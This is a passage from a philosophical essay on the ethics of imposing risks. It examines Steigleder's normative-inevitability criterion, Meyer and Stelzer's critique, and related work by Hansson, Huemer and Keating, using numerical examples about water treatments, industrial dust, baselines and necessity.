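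Risks are also hard to compare when they threaten different numbers of people. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, compares a 0.001 probability of an accident that kills fifty people with a 0.1 probability of one that kills one person. The expected number of deaths is 0.05 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. A government that faces thousands of such choices can be confident of saving lives by always choosing the option with fewer expected deaths, because chance effects even out. Hansson sees no compelling reason to follow this rule in an isolated decision. Normative inevitability applies to standing practices, where the same risks recur year after year, so expected numbers are a better guide there than in a one-off emergency. They are a poor guide to disasters such as nuclear war, after which there may be no more decisions to even out the result.

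### When nobody knows the probabilities

Calculations like these need probabilities, and often nobody has reliable ones. Steigleder therefore doubts that people should weight the possible harms of climate change by their estimated probability. Meyer and Stelzer agree that the estimates are always problematic but think people should make the best ones they can. They argue that without any probabilities, nobody could compare a merely possible violation of a future person's basic right with the certain violation of a less basic right today. They also deny that the method plays down catastrophes. As the philosopher John Broome has argued, an unlikely outcome can be so bad that it matters more than the likely ones.

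This answers the charge of complacency better than it answers the doubt about the numbers. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing 100 million people means 100,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-100,000 chance means 1,000. If preventing the catastrophe would itself kill 20,000 people, whether prevention is justified depends entirely on which probability is right, and there may be little evidence to choose between them for an event that has never happened.

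Precise figures from experts can also mislead. Hansson observes that, for someone outside the field, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk. Suppose engineers put the yearly chance of a fatal leak at a plant at one in a million, but there is one chance in 1,000 that they have overlooked something and the true figure is one in 100. A neighbour of the plant should then put the risk at about eleven in a million, eleven times the engineers' estimate.

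Studies of disease in human populations can miss serious risks. As a rule of thumb, Hansson explains, they can reliably detect an increase only if it is about 10 percent or more of the existing rate. About one person in ten dies of a common disease such as coronary disease, so an exposure could add almost one percentage point to that risk without being noticed. An increase from 10 to 10.5 percent would mean 50,000 extra deaths among ten million people. That increase is far larger than the risks usually proposed as small enough to ignore, which are one in 100,000 or one in a million. If studies can detect the deaths a practice prevents but not the deaths it causes, the practice will look safer than it is.

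Rough estimates can still settle some comparisons. If a practice causes between 10 and 100 deaths a year and prevents between 500 and 5,000, it averts the greater risk even if the true figures are at the least favourable ends of these ranges. If it causes between 10 and 1,000 deaths and prevents between 100 and 5,000, the ranges overlap, and the estimates don't show which risk is greater. EKAH's *Ethik des Risikos*, a book from a Swiss ethics committee, describes three theories for decisions under risk. Bayesians assign probabilities to the possible outcomes and choose the option with the best expected result. The maximin principle is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here it favours the practice, which would cause at most 1,000 deaths, while giving it up could lead to 5,000. The precautionary principle is to guard against a serious danger before there is proof of it,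 which is little help when both keeping the practice and giving it up may be dangerous.

Steigleder thinks it may be right to do too much rather than too little against catastrophic risks, but he makes a similar reservation for countermeasures that themselves carry risks of that size. His rule that the agent bears the burden of argument would count against the practice in the second case, because its defenders cannot show that it prevents more deaths than it causes. This is sensible when the practice endangers people for someone else's benefit. But when the same people face both dangers, refusing the practice is not clearly the cautious choice for them. The burden of argument should then require the agent to investigate and disclose its findings, but should not by itself decide whether the practice is justified.

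### One person and 20,000 others

Even exact probabilities leave room for disagreement. Suppose one worker is trapped in a chemical store and has a 90 percent chance of dying. Rescuers can certainly free the worker, but only by releasing a gas that gives each of 20,000 people nearby a one-in-10,000 chance of death. The worker's risk is 9,000 times that of any neighbour. In total, however, the rescue costs

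20,000 × 0.0001 = 2

expected deaths to avert 0.9. If the neighbours' risks are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them dies is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 86 percent,

and the chance that two or more die is about 59 percent.

Anyone who minimises expected deaths must leave the worker in the store. The high-risk view in *Rights Against High-Level Risk Impositions* leads to the opposite result if one in 10,000 counts as a low risk, because the rescue then infringes none of the neighbours' rights. This holds however many neighbours are exposed. With two million, there would be 200 expected deaths, but each neighbour would still face only a one in 10,000 risk.

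Contractualists, who hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects, disagree about this case. Those who judge ex ante compare people's prospects. The worker can complain of a 90 percent chance of death and each neighbour of at most a 0.01 percent chance, so on this view the rescuers should go ahead. Those who judge ex post consider the people whom the action will actually harm, even if nobody can yet name them. A neighbour who dies of the gas loses as much as the worker would, and there will very likely be such a neighbour. The small size of each neighbour's risk then no longer favours the rescue, and if the complaints are equally strong, the greater number of expected deaths may rule it out. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends the ex post view as a serious option but acknowledges that it seems to forbid many socially valuable and intuitively permissible activities.

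In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) shows that a theory leaves out something important if it considers only a limit on the risk to each individual. Suppose nobody may impose more than a 10 percent risk of wrongful death on any one person. A soldier can end a war in two ways, either of which would save many more lives than it takes. The soldier can shoot a man who has a 10.1 percent chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or let a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. The limit forbids the shot but permits the missile, because each inhabitant of the ten cities faces a risk of exactly 10 percent.

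Steigleder's theory gives a less direct answer. The rescue makes the neighbours less safe and gives them nothing in return, so it cannot be normatively inevitable and would have to qualify as an emergency. The 2018 criterion for emergencies permits the rescue if it is applied to each neighbour separately. But Steigleder allows emergency exceptions because the risk will very probably not result in harm, and here somebody will probably die. That reason seems more fundamental than the wording of the criterion, so on his theory the rescuers should probably not release the gas.

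The result could change if the gas either disperses harmlessly or, with a probability of one in 10,000, kills all 20,000 people at once. Each neighbour's risk and the expected number of deaths stay the same, but there is a 99.99 percent chance that nobody dies. This case fits Steigleder's explanation of emergencies much better, but it is also the kind of catastrophic danger about which he urges special precaution.

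The conflict between individual risks and totals is less severe when the rescue is a general policy. Suppose a town of 20,001 people expects one such accident, and everyone is equally likely to be the trapped worker. Without rescues, each inhabitant's risk of dying in the accident is 0.9 divided by 20,001, or about 4.5 in 100,000. If the town always releases the gas, that risk rises to about 10 in 100,000. Every inhabitant then has a reason to oppose the policy, including the one who will later be trapped. Because normative inevitability applies to standing practices, it can often reflect numbers in this way without requiring anyone to add up different people's losses. This doesn't work if only the workers at the chemical store are ever in danger of being trapped.

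### Adding up risks to rights

Meyer and Stelzer prefer to add up the losses openly. Their theory is a form of sufficientarianism, the view that it is especially important for everyone to have enough, which here means having one's basic needs met and being able to lead a minimally autonomous life. To compare policies, a decision-maker estimates each possible violation of a right, multiplies it by its probability and adds the results across everyone affected, including people not yet born. Losses that leave someone below the threshold of basic needs count for more, and increasingly so the worse off the person would be. With losses counted as negative, the best policy is the one with the highest weighted total. Meyer and Stelzer also call the theory risk-averse because it gives potential losses more weight than potential gains.

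The extra weight is limited. A stricter theory would give basic needs absolute priority, so that no gain above the threshold could outweigh any loss below it. Meyer and Stelzer reject this theory because it would forbid every realistic policy, since each carries some chance of pushing somebody below the threshold.

The outcome can depend on how much extra weight basic needs receive. Suppose a policy benefits each of 10,000 comfortable people by one unit of well-being and gives each of 100 others a 10 percent chance of losing sixty units below the threshold. The total benefit is 10,000 units and the expected loss is 600. If losses below the threshold count five times as much as other changes, the weighted loss is 3,000 units and the policy is worthwhile. If they count twenty times as much, it is 12,000 units and the policy is wrong. Meyer and Stelzer name the factors that should influence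 the weighing but do not quantify them.

In the example of the trapped worker, Meyer and Stelzer's theory seems to require leaving the worker in the store. Death is equally bad for everyone, and two expected deaths outweigh the worker's 0.9. Giving priority to the person with the worst prospects would reverse this result if the worker's risk were weighted more than about 2.2 times as heavily as the others'. But they weight the outcomes people may suffer, and they give a likely bad outcome no extra weight beyond its probability.

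Meyer and Stelzer accept that, in "highly bizarre conditions", their theory could require infringing the basic rights of one or very few people so that many others can enjoy benefits above the threshold. They do not regard this as an objection to the theory, but they also say they agree with Steigleder that nobody may sacrifice people to increase the well-being of others. Giving basic needs a high weight makes such sacrifices rare, but only a rule that does not depend on the total benefit can exclude them.

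### Creating risks and choosing among them

Steigleder does add up risks to decide which existing danger to reduce first. Meyer and Stelzer think that he cannot confine adding up to this task, for three main reasons. First, people can rarely separate choosing among existing risks from creating new ones in practice. A climate policy reduces some dangers and introduces others, and Steigleder admits that strategies for reducing risks usually do both. Second, he allows maximising only where the decision-makers' own rights are not affected, but they usually are. Third, he sometimes lets an agent's rights take precedence over the same rights of the people affected. Meyer and Stelzer think this could excuse the agent from a duty even when fulfilling it would protect the basic rights of very many others.

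Steigleder's own chapter in *Rights-Based Ethics* distinguishes two perspectives on rights, and this distinction could be used to reply. From the internal perspective, a person considers other people's rights together with their own. Someone who could save a drowning stranger only by risking their own life does not have to try, even if an impartial observer would prefer the stranger to survive. From the external perspective, a helper's own rights are not at stake. If the helper cannot save everyone in need and none of them has a special claim on the helper, the helper must save as many as possible. Steigleder here rejects the philosopher John Taurek's 1977 claim that the number of people in need is not in itself a reason to help the larger group.

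The external perspective explains why creating a risk differs from choosing among risks. Suppose a rescue team can either free the trapped worker or seal a leak that already exposes each of 20,000 people to a one-in-10,000 chance of death. Nobody has a special claim on the team, so it should seal the leak and prevent the larger number of expected deaths. Now suppose it can seal the leak only by forcing a technician into a room where the technician has a 90 percent chance of dying. Adding up expected deaths still favours sealing the leak, but Steigleder would forbid it. The team itself would put the technician in danger, so the technician has a claim against the team that the people outside do not have.

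Hansson discusses a closely related case, in which an agent can either send in a repairman, who would have a 0.9 probability of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.001 probability of dying. Hansson thinks a rational decision-maker may refuse to send the repairman, to avoid treating one person unfairly, even though releasing the gas means ten expected deaths. That is a lot of expected deaths to accept for this reason, and by releasing the gas the agent would be endangering the neighbours too.

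The distinction between the two perspectives also answers much of the objection about the decision-makers' own rights. Officials who plan a flood barrier may live in the flood zone, but they decide on behalf of the state, and Steigleder requires states to take the external perspective towards their own inhabitants. He allows a state to protect its own inhabitants before people in other countries, but his examples concern limits on the duty to help, such as how many refugees a country must admit. They do not justify a state in protecting itself by shifting dangers onto other countries.

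The objection about mixed policies is harder to answer. Sometimes the new danger created by a protective measure is easy to identify, as when a flood barrier diverts water towards a village that used to stay dry. The villagers then have a claim against the builders, however much the barrier protects the city. But a climate policy may alter weather, food prices and energy supplies worldwide, and nobody can say which later deaths it caused and which it merely failed to prevent. The distinction gives little guidance in such cases. Normative inevitability is more useful, because applying it means comparing people's overall risks with and without a practice and does not require tracing each danger to its origin.

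The objection about precedence is strongest when it concerns future generations. People alive today both impose risks on each other and bear them, but people who live two centuries from now can never endanger anyone alive today. Meyer and Stelzer conclude that present people should assess their duties impartially, even if this is very demanding. They expect the demands to be bearable, because providing food, shelter, basic health care and education costs far less than matching the comforts of rich countries. Steigleder can hold that nobody has to give up the necessities of life for future people, but it does not follow that present people may keep every convenience that endangers future people.

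### Whether income and convenience count

The disagreement about totals leads to a disagreement about what to include in them. In *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty*, Van de Poel (2025) lists rival principles for deciding when a risk is acceptable. The traditional principle is that total benefits must outweigh total risks. Profit, comfort and saved time all count as benefits under this principle, whereas only the prevention of greater R-risks counts under Steigleder's criterion.

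Suppose a new heating system would cause 110 deaths a year and prevent 100, while saving each of ten million households 500 euros a year. The total saving is five billion euros a year, or 500 million for each of the ten additional deaths. Most cost-benefit analysts would easily approve the system, but it fails Steigleder's criterion on a strict reading. His defence of market economies suggests a more careful reading, because he values the wealth they create for protecting people's rights. If poorer households spend part of their savings on food and medicine, and this prevents another twenty deaths, the system prevents more deaths than it causes. On this reading, income counts only as far as it protects something people need, so money spent on heating a swimming pool would not count.

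The difficulty is that the swimming pool can then never outweigh any R-risk, however slight the risk and however many pools there are. Protection against R-risks has what philosophers call lexical priority over convenience, in the way that every word beginning with A comes before every word beginning with B. Huemer argues that such priorities break down when it is uncertain whether an action will do the harm in question. Their defenders have three options:

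- They can forbid any action that has any chance of doing the harm. Since almost everything has some chance of killing someone, this forbids almost everything.
- They can forbid only actions that are certain to do the harm. Since almost nothing is certain, the priority then almost never applies.
- They can set a threshold. Suppose an agent may create up to a one-in-10,000 chance of killing someone for the sake of a large enough convenience. Two conveniences that each carry a chance of 0.6 in 10,000 are then permissible, whether or not the agent chooses the other one. Together, however, they carry a chance of about 1.2 in 10,000, so it is wrong to choose both.

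Steigleder avoids the first two options by permitting A-risks, but A-risks require "sufficient" control, which implies something like a threshold, so the third problem remains. The same problem arises with car exhaust, which becomes an R-risk only when many people drive. Steigleder reasonably concludes that the state must regulate total exhaust, but this means that whether one person's drive is permissible depends on what other drivers do.

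Huemer considers how a defence of this kind would apply to criminal courts. Suppose the highest acceptable chance of punishing an innocent person is one percent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is below one in 100,000. If the limit covers all trials together, a million convictions near even that strict standard will almost certainly exceed it, and the courts must close. If it covers each juror's trials separately, experienced jurors will need stronger evidence than new ones. Steigleder can avoid this result for courts because they prevent greater dangers than they create, but he cannot use the same defence for practices whose only advantage is convenience.

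Huemer's solution is to give each moral reason a large but finite weight and multiply it by the probability that the reason applies. Rights can still prevail in all but extreme circumstances. If normative inevitability worked this way, income and convenience would count a little. They could decide between two heating systems that are almost equally dangerous, but they could not justify choosing one that is clearly more dangerous. This seems better than excluding them completely, since it is hard to believe that a country must give up any amount of prosperity to avoid the slightest increase in risk. However, it implies that enough convenience could in principle justify a small R-risk, and a defender of strong rights will want to set that amount very high.

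### The choice of baseline

A practice averts a risk only in comparison with some other situation. Suppose a country is considering a gas network for heating and has estimated how many people would die each winter from cold, fires and fumes in four situations:

| Situation | Deaths a year |
|---|---|
| No heating technology | 10,000 |
| Coal stoves, now in use | 1,200 |
| The gas network | 800 |
| Insulated houses with electric heating | 300 |

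Compared with no heating, the gas network saves 9,200 lives a year, and compared with the coal stoves it saves 400. Compared with electric heating, it causes 500 more deaths a year. If the country already had electric heating, the gas network would also be worse than the status quo, although the network itself would be no more dangerous.

Steigleder uses more than one of these baselines. When he argues that modern technologies make people safer, he points to the natural dangers they protect residents of industrial countries from. When he discusses market economies, he asks whether the available alternatives would bring greater risks. Two of the principles that van de Poel lists differ in the same way. One requires only that benefits exceed risks, and the other also requires that no other activity with the same ends have a higher expected value.

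A baseline without any technology sets too low a standard. Almost any heating system is safer than freezing, so a badly made stove would pass as easily as a good one. And if the government rejected the gas network, people wouldn't freeze, because they would keep their coal stoves.

The status quo is more realistic, but it may already include an injustice. For example, a factory's waste might kill twenty people a year in the town downstream. The owner then installs a new process that kills ten a year and claims to have averted the greater risk. Meyer and Stelzer draw a useful distinction for such cases. An action can harm people by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, or by leaving them worse off than they ought to be, measured against the threshold of basic needs. The new process benefits the town by the first standard, but the owner is still harming it by the second.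 A company should not be able to meet the greater-risk condition by reducing a danger it had no right to create.

Using the best alternative as the baseline avoids both problems, but it makes the greater-risk condition test whether a safer method exists, which the necessity condition already covers. Keeping the two conditions separate is clearer. For the greater-risk condition, the baseline should be what people would actually do without the practice, excluding dangers that the agent has wrongfully created. The gas network then meets this condition in a country with coal stoves, and the electric alternative becomes a reason to doubt that the network is necessary.

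The baseline also changes as people come to depend on a practice. A town that has never had electricity has wells, wood stoves and paper records. A modern city has replaced most of these, so a long power cut would endanger people in hospitals and high-rise flats who might have been safer in a city built to do without electricity. The operator of an established technology can therefore argue that life without it would be terrible, when the technology helped to create that danger. This baseline is the right one for deciding whether to switch the technology off tomorrow, but a decision about whether to introduce it, or to phase it out over twenty years, should be based on a comparison with a society that has had time to build something else.

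## The condition that no safer means would do

A country that replaces its coal stoves with a gas network may save lives and still choose wrongly if electric heating would have saved more. The necessity condition rules out such choices. How many it rules out depends on when a safer method counts as averting the same danger and when that method is truly unavailable.

### Three readings of the condition

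Steigleder's changing treatment of alternatives allows at least three readings of the condition:

- On the risk-free reading, a risky practice is necessary if no risk-free option averts the danger.
- On the least-risk reading, it is necessary if no less risky option averts the danger.
- On the effectiveness reading, it is necessary if no other option averts the danger as reliably or effectively.

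Suppose a waterborne disease kills 100 people a year in a country that can adopt one of three measures. A hygiene campaign would harm nobody but leave 30 deaths a year. Technology T, a chemical treatment for the water supply, would leave 5 deaths from the disease and cause 10 by poisoning. Technology U, a milder treatment, would leave 10 and cause 2.

| Option | Deaths from the disease | Deaths from the measure | Total |
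|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Hygiene campaign | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Technology T | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Technology U | 10 | 2 | 12 |

On the risk-free reading, the result depends on what "avert" means. If averting the disease means ending it, the campaign does not avert it, and the country may choose either T or U. If averting it means preventing most of the deaths, the campaign does avert it, and the country may choose neither treatment, although both would leave fewer people dead than the campaign. Either way, the verdict on T and U is the same because neither is free of risk, so this reading gives no reason to prefer one to the other. If averting means ending, the reading would not even exclude a treatment that left 10 deaths and caused 60, which is far worse than the campaign.

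The least-risk reading separates T from U only once someone has decided how much protection is enough. If up to 30 people may die of the disease, the country must choose the campaign. If the limit is 10, it must choose U, which poisons fewer people than T. If the limit is 5, only T meets it. A ministry that prefers T can therefore justify it by setting a strict limit on deaths from the disease, even though T leaves more people dead in total than U.

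The effectiveness reading needs no target, but taken literally it permits both treatments. The campaign prevents 70 deaths from the disease, U prevents 90 and T prevents 95, so no method safer than T is as effective as T, and no method safer than U is as effective as U. Switching from U to T, though, would prevent five deaths from the disease and cause eight from poisoning, so it is strange to call T more effective. The reading is plausible only if effectiveness takes account of the harm a method does, and then only U passes.

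In effect, this applies the greater-risk condition to every increase in risk as well as to the practice as a whole. Moving from the campaign to U causes 2 deaths and prevents 20. T looks well justified on its own because it prevents 95 deaths and causes 10, but moving from U to T causes 8 more deaths and prevents only 5 more.

Reliability can reverse the result. Suppose that in some years U fails completely, so that 100 people die of the disease in addition to the two whom U poisons. If *q* is the share of years in which this happens, the average number of deaths with U is

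12 + 90*q*,

which exceeds T's 15 deaths once U fails more often than one year in thirty.

The country may also be able to combine measures. If the campaign prevents 70 percent of the remaining deaths from disease whichever treatment the country uses, then the campaign and U together leave three deaths from disease and two from poisoning. That total of five is far lower than under any single measure. A defender of T who compares it with each alternative separately will overlook this combination, which is the best option.

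### Lessons from the ethics of self-defence

Philosophers have long held that a person under attack may use force only if it is necessary to avert the threat. In an example from *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), someone who can stop a murderous attacker either by killing her or by breaking her leg must break her leg. This is the least-risk reading applied to a fight. The article shows that this reading needs amending, and most of the amendments also matter for technologies.

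It matters, for instance, who suffers the harm. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, Jeff McMahan describes a victim who can incapacitate a culpable attacker either by breaking his arm or, without harming him, by breaking an innocent person's finger. The broken finger is the smaller harm, but McMahan denies that necessity requires the victim to choose it. Similarly, suppose T would kill ten people who drink the treated water, while U would kill two people in a downstream village that has its own clean wells. U would kill fewer people, but it would endanger people it does not protect. U would therefore not make T unnecessary unless the villagers agreed to U or someone found a way to protect them.

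People can also choose only among options they know about. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* includes the case of a defender who shoots and kills an attacker without knowing that a hidden button under the desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them. According to the article, the shot was necessary because a reasonable person with the same evidence would have seen no less harmful way to survive. If necessity depended on all the facts, almost no lethal defence would qualify, since a shot somewhere else on the attacker's body would nearly always have disabled her without killing her. Most technologies would fail the same test, because later generations usually discover safer ones.

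A manufacturer may be responsible for injuries caused by an unknown danger even if it had no reason to look for another material. The legal scholar Gregory Keating, in *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding harm*, discusses a hospital technologist in Wisconsin who wore up to 40 pairs of latex gloves per shift and developed a severe allergy and then asthma. When she became sensitised, the medical community did not know that latex could do this. The state's supreme court still held the gloves defective, because people who wear protective clothing reasonably expect it not to injure them.

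The hardest amendment concerns the chance of success. Suppose the defender has a 0.5 chance of stopping the attacker by disarming her, which would break her rib, and a 0.9 chance by shooting her dead. A rule that favours the least harmful option with some chance of success would require disarming her, even if that had only a 0.1 chance of working. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* therefore considers a rule that compares an act only with options that offer an equal or better chance of success, provided the harm is proportionate to the threat. This rule resembles the literal effectiveness reading and has the same weakness, since a tiny improvement in the defender's chances could justify killing the attacker instead of injuring her.

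Imposing a risk on people who drink tap water is harder to justify than harming a murderous attacker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains that a culpable attacker has no right against necessary defensive force and no claim to compensation afterwards. An innocent person harmed as the lesser evil, however, keeps his right not to be killed. For example, a bystander may divert a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side-track, where it will kill a workman, only if the good is substantially greater than the harm.

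People a technology endangers are much more like the workman than the attacker. Compared with the campaign, U averts ten deaths for each death it causes, while T averts only two and a half. If the people the treatment killed would have had little to fear from the disease, U might be justified and T might not, even if U and T were never available together. This difference matters less if everyone drinks the same water and faces the same disease. T would then halve each person's risk of death compared with the campaign, and people would have good reason to want it if they could not have U.

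### No other way, or no other way yet

A safer method may exist but be out of reach for now. Steigleder counts a risk as inevitable if a society has no other way to avert the greater danger, or if taking the safer way would mean neglecting more urgent tasks, such as reducing a worse risk.

T's risks are inevitable in the stronger sense if nobody has invented U and the campaign is the only alternative. Now suppose the country already uses T and U is available. Replacing T with U would save three lives a year and cost 60 million euros a year. A malaria programme would cost the same and save 200 lives, and the country can afford only one of the two. On Steigleder's view, the country may keep T for now and fund the malaria programme.

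This is sensible if the people who drink the water are also the people at risk of malaria. If malaria occurs only in a distant province, the government would be exposing one group to avoidable poisoning to help another. Steigleder elsewhere forbids practices that do this permanently. He can reply that the delay is temporary, but that reply becomes weaker each year. The government also supplies the poisonous water itself, so a theory that gives people a claim against those who endanger them should not treat making the water safe as just one more useful project.

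The claim that other tasks are more urgent should therefore meet a high standard. It fails if the government spends the 60 million euros on a stadium, or if it could pay for both programmes with a modest tax increase. It no longer holds once malaria is under control. Steigleder judges inevitability by the options available to a whole society, so a water company cannot establish inevitability by showing that its own budget is too small. The state might be able to pay for U, or require all water companies to use it and let them raise their prices.

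### How much cost makes a safer option unavailable

Almost any safer method is available to those willing to sacrifice enough for it, so the necessity condition requires a view about how much sacrifice is too much. Keating compares three standards that American law applies to dangerous activities.

A safe-level standard requires people to reduce a risk until it is no longer significant, whatever the cost. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, for example, limits pesticide residues to a level at which there is "reasonable certainty that no harm will result", with an additional margin for infants and children. A feasibility standard requires people to reduce a significant risk as far as they can without endangering the long-term survival of the activity. The Clean Air Act similarly requires the greatest reduction in hazardous emissions that the Environmental Protection Agency considers achievable,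 taking cost into account. Cost-benefit analysis, usually the least strict of the three, requires a precaution only if the harm prevented is worth more than the precaution costs.

These standards can lead to very different results. Suppose dust in an industry kills 20 workers a year, and the firms can reduce it in four successive steps:

| Step | Cost a year | Deaths prevented a year | Cost per death prevented |
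|---|---|---|---|
| Better ventilation | $10 million | 10 | $1 million |
| Wet cutting | $20 million | 5 | $4 million |
| Sealed machines | $60 million | 3 | $20 million |
| Full automation | $500 million | 1 | $500 million |

An analyst who values a life at $5 million, Keating's illustrative figure, would require nothing beyond wet cutting and accept five deaths a year. If the industry can spend $150 million a year before firms start to close, the feasibility standard also requires sealed machines, leaving two deaths a year. A safe-level standard could require full automation, or the end of the industry, if the remaining risk was significant.

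The legal scholars Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner consider the feasibility standard irrational because it rests on neither a theory of well-being nor a theory of duties. To a cost-benefit analyst, spending $20 million to save a life worth $5 million wastes $15 million. Keating replies that cost-benefit analysis treats death and disability as costs like any others. Serious injury takes away abilities that people need for almost any purpose, and few benefits add as much to those abilities. Avoiding such injuries should therefore take priority, and only something of comparable value can justify a significant risk of them.

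Keating's reply fits Steigleder's theory well, since both start from what people need to be able to act. The feasibility standard fits less well, because it makes the required precautions depend on what an industry can afford. Two industries with equally deadly dust would have different duties if one was highly profitable and the other was close to bankruptcy. Under Steigleder's criterion, an industry's survival does not matter in itself. If the firms make decorative worktops, closing them would expose hardly anyone to a greater danger, so no level of deadly dust from them counts as inevitable. If they make pipes for drinking water, closing them could be dangerous, but the state may be able to subsidise the sealed machines. Lost jobs count where they threaten people's livelihoods, though less than damage to workers' lungs, because lost income is easier to replace.

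Comparable value is a better test. A safer method is too expensive if paying for it would deprive people of protection at least as important as the protection it would provide. The $60 million for sealed machines would save three lives. If the money would otherwise go to hospitals and save ten lives, the firms or the state may have a reason to wait, subject to the same limits as in the malaria example. They have no such reason if it would otherwise go to shareholders who already have enough to live on. Calculating the cost per life saved is still useful because it helps show what else the money could protect.

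Keating also finds a norm of feasibility in rescues. When miners are trapped underground, people spend whatever it takes to reach them, although the same money might save more lives through better safety equipment. He defends this as an expression of solidarity. Solidarity is a good reason to rescue the miners, but a poor guide to which tasks are more urgent in the long run. Nobody can yet identify the people who will die of poisoned water or dust, and a government that always gives priority to identified victims may never protect them.

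### Emergencies that people bring on themselves

A country may have no alternative to T because it never paid anyone to look for one. Unlike a person under attack, a society usually has time to search for safer options, so the evidence it has depends partly on its earlier decisions. Excluding from the baseline any dangers that the agent wrongfully created does not solve this problem, because the country failed to develop a better remedy but did not create the disease.

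The law allows people to harm others' property in an emergency but attaches conditions. Keating discusses *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a 1910 Minnesota case in which a ship stayed tied to a dock during a violent storm and damaged it. The shipowner was entitled to save the ship but had to pay for the damage. Nobody was at fault for that storm. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American model statute, people who recklessly or negligently cause an emergency cannot plead necessity against a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence. Suppose someone recklessly starts a fire and then burns down a neighbour's barn to keep the fire from reaching a village. That person may have a defence to a charge of destroying the barn deliberately, but not to a charge of destroying it recklessly.

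International law is stricter, because a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency. The UN's International Law Commission included this rule in the articles on state responsibility it adopted in 2001. The International Court of Justice had taken the same view in 1997, after Hungary abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube and cited the danger to the environment. The court held that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if it had proved the danger, because it had helped bring the situation about.

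According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers of self-defence offer a moral reason for such rules by comparing a person who knowingly does something risky to a gambler. If the gamble goes badly and someone has to suffer, they argue, it is fairer for the gambler to suffer than an innocent victim. Critics reply that gambling is optional, so it seems unfair to treat people as gamblers when they did what their evidence indicated they were morally required to do. The same distinction applies to societies. A government that ignored promising research on U gambled with other people's lives, whereas one that chose T thirty years ago after a careful search was at worst mistaken.

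Even so, the strict rule in international law would be a bad one for public health. If past neglect made T impermissible, the country would have to rely on the hygiene campaign, and 30 people a year would die instead of 15, though the additional victims were not to blame for the neglect. A better rule would permit T for now but hold the government responsible for its neglect. The government would have to develop U as quickly as it reasonably could and answer for the avoidable deaths in the meantime. If developing U took ten years, T would cause 30 more deaths over that period than U would have.

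Anyone who claims that T is inevitable must therefore specify when. T may be inevitable this year but avoidable within ten years, so a government that does nothing for those ten years cannot then make the same claim. A company that buys the patent for U and keeps U off the market also cannot claim that T is inevitable, because it could make U available at once.

### The argument that others will act anyway

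Companies often say that competition leaves them no choice, and AI developers make similar arguments. Steigleder considers an employer who exposes workers to dangerous chemicals and says safer production would make the business unprofitable. If the employer closed the factory, the workers might be no better off. Steigleder concludes that moral appeals to individuals cannot solve this problem and that it requires general rules, though he does not claim to resolve it.

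A company may claim that its own dangerous product displaces a worse one. Suppose a careful company could supply a whole country with a water treatment that kills 10 people a year. If it stays out of the market, a careless rival will supply the whole country with a treatment that kills 14. The careful company would save four lives a year by taking over the whole market. If it took only half, there would be 5 + 7 = 12 deaths, and it would save two. But if the two companies then competed by spending less on testing, and deaths rose to 16, its entry would result in two more deaths a year than if it had stayed out. The company therefore needs evidence of how its entry would change the total number of deaths, not just evidence that its product is safer than the rival's.

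Even a company that does reduce the number of deaths has not shown that the risk is inevitable. It treats its rival's conduct as fixed, and the rival can do the same. A regulator could require both companies to sell U, which would reduce total deaths from disease and poisoning to 12. Steigleder's standard is based on the options of the whole society, so the continued sale of the more dangerous treatments would be avoidable. At most, the careful company could defend its own part in the market until the government acts, and it could not do so honestly while lobbying against the rule that would end the emergency.

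### Whether inevitability remains undefined

Meyer and Stelzer object that Steigleder never explains what "normative inevitability" means or how to tell when a risk is inevitable. They think he should combine his reasons for permitting R-risks into a single account.

The complaint about meaning goes too far, since Steigleder distinguishes a society that has no other way from one that has more urgent tasks. The complaint about method is fair, because his distinction gives no way to choose between T and U, or to decide whether $60 million is too much to pay for sealed machines. The effectiveness reading largely fills this gap if it takes account of the harm a method causes and applies to every increase in risk. An official who used it would have to compare T with U and with any workable combination of measures, and would reject T unless U was unreliable, imposed unacceptable risks on outsiders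 or deprived people of equally important protection.

Under the effectiveness reading, a society must still judge how much danger a practice must avert for each death it causes among people who gain little from it, and how hard it must search before it may say that it knows of no alternative. Meyer and Stelzer's own theory similarly does not specify how much weight basic needs should have. When everyone faces the same dangers, their method and Steigleder's will usually favour the same option, here U. They can favour different options when U's two victims live in the village downstream, because a weighted total could still favour U, while Steigleder would first require that the villagers were better protected too.

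## Whether every affected person must be better protected

In the water treatment example, fewer people would die under U than under T, but the villagers downstream could still object to U under the each-person condition because it would make them less safe. This condition distinguishes normative inevitability from a count of lives saved more clearly than any other, and it is the most likely to rule out a technology that would save many people.

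### What Steigleder requires

In 2012 Steigleder derived the condition from the equality of everyone's rights. A practice may impose R-risks only if "each one of the affected parties is better off" in the protection of their rights, even after counting the new risks. His 2018 phrase, greater risks "to all affected", is less clear. A dam that ends a drought averts a danger to a whole country, including the people who live just below the dam, but they may now be in more danger from the dam bursting than they were from the drought. The 2012 wording would then exclude the dam unless someone made the people below it safer, and nothing suggests that he has changed his mind.

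The condition concerns each person's overall protection. Someone whose large risk of freezing is replaced by a small risk of electrocution is better protected, even though their risk of electrocution has grown. People may also benefit unequally. If a technology lowers one person's yearly risk of death from 10 to 2 in 100,000 and another's from 10 to 9 in 100,000, both are better protected.

Steigleder does not accept every inequality of this kind. Ideally, the burdens of different risks would balance out over time, but he allows that an equal distribution may be unattainable, or may leave everyone less safe. He adapts an argument from *A Theory of Justice* by the American philosopher John Rawls, who accepted an unequal society if its least advantaged members could expect to gain as much as possible from the inequality. Paying doctors more than porters may be fair, for example, if porters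 would be worse off under equal pay. Similarly, an unequal distribution of risks may be acceptable if the people who face the greatest risks would do worse under a more equal one. Two further requirements apply:

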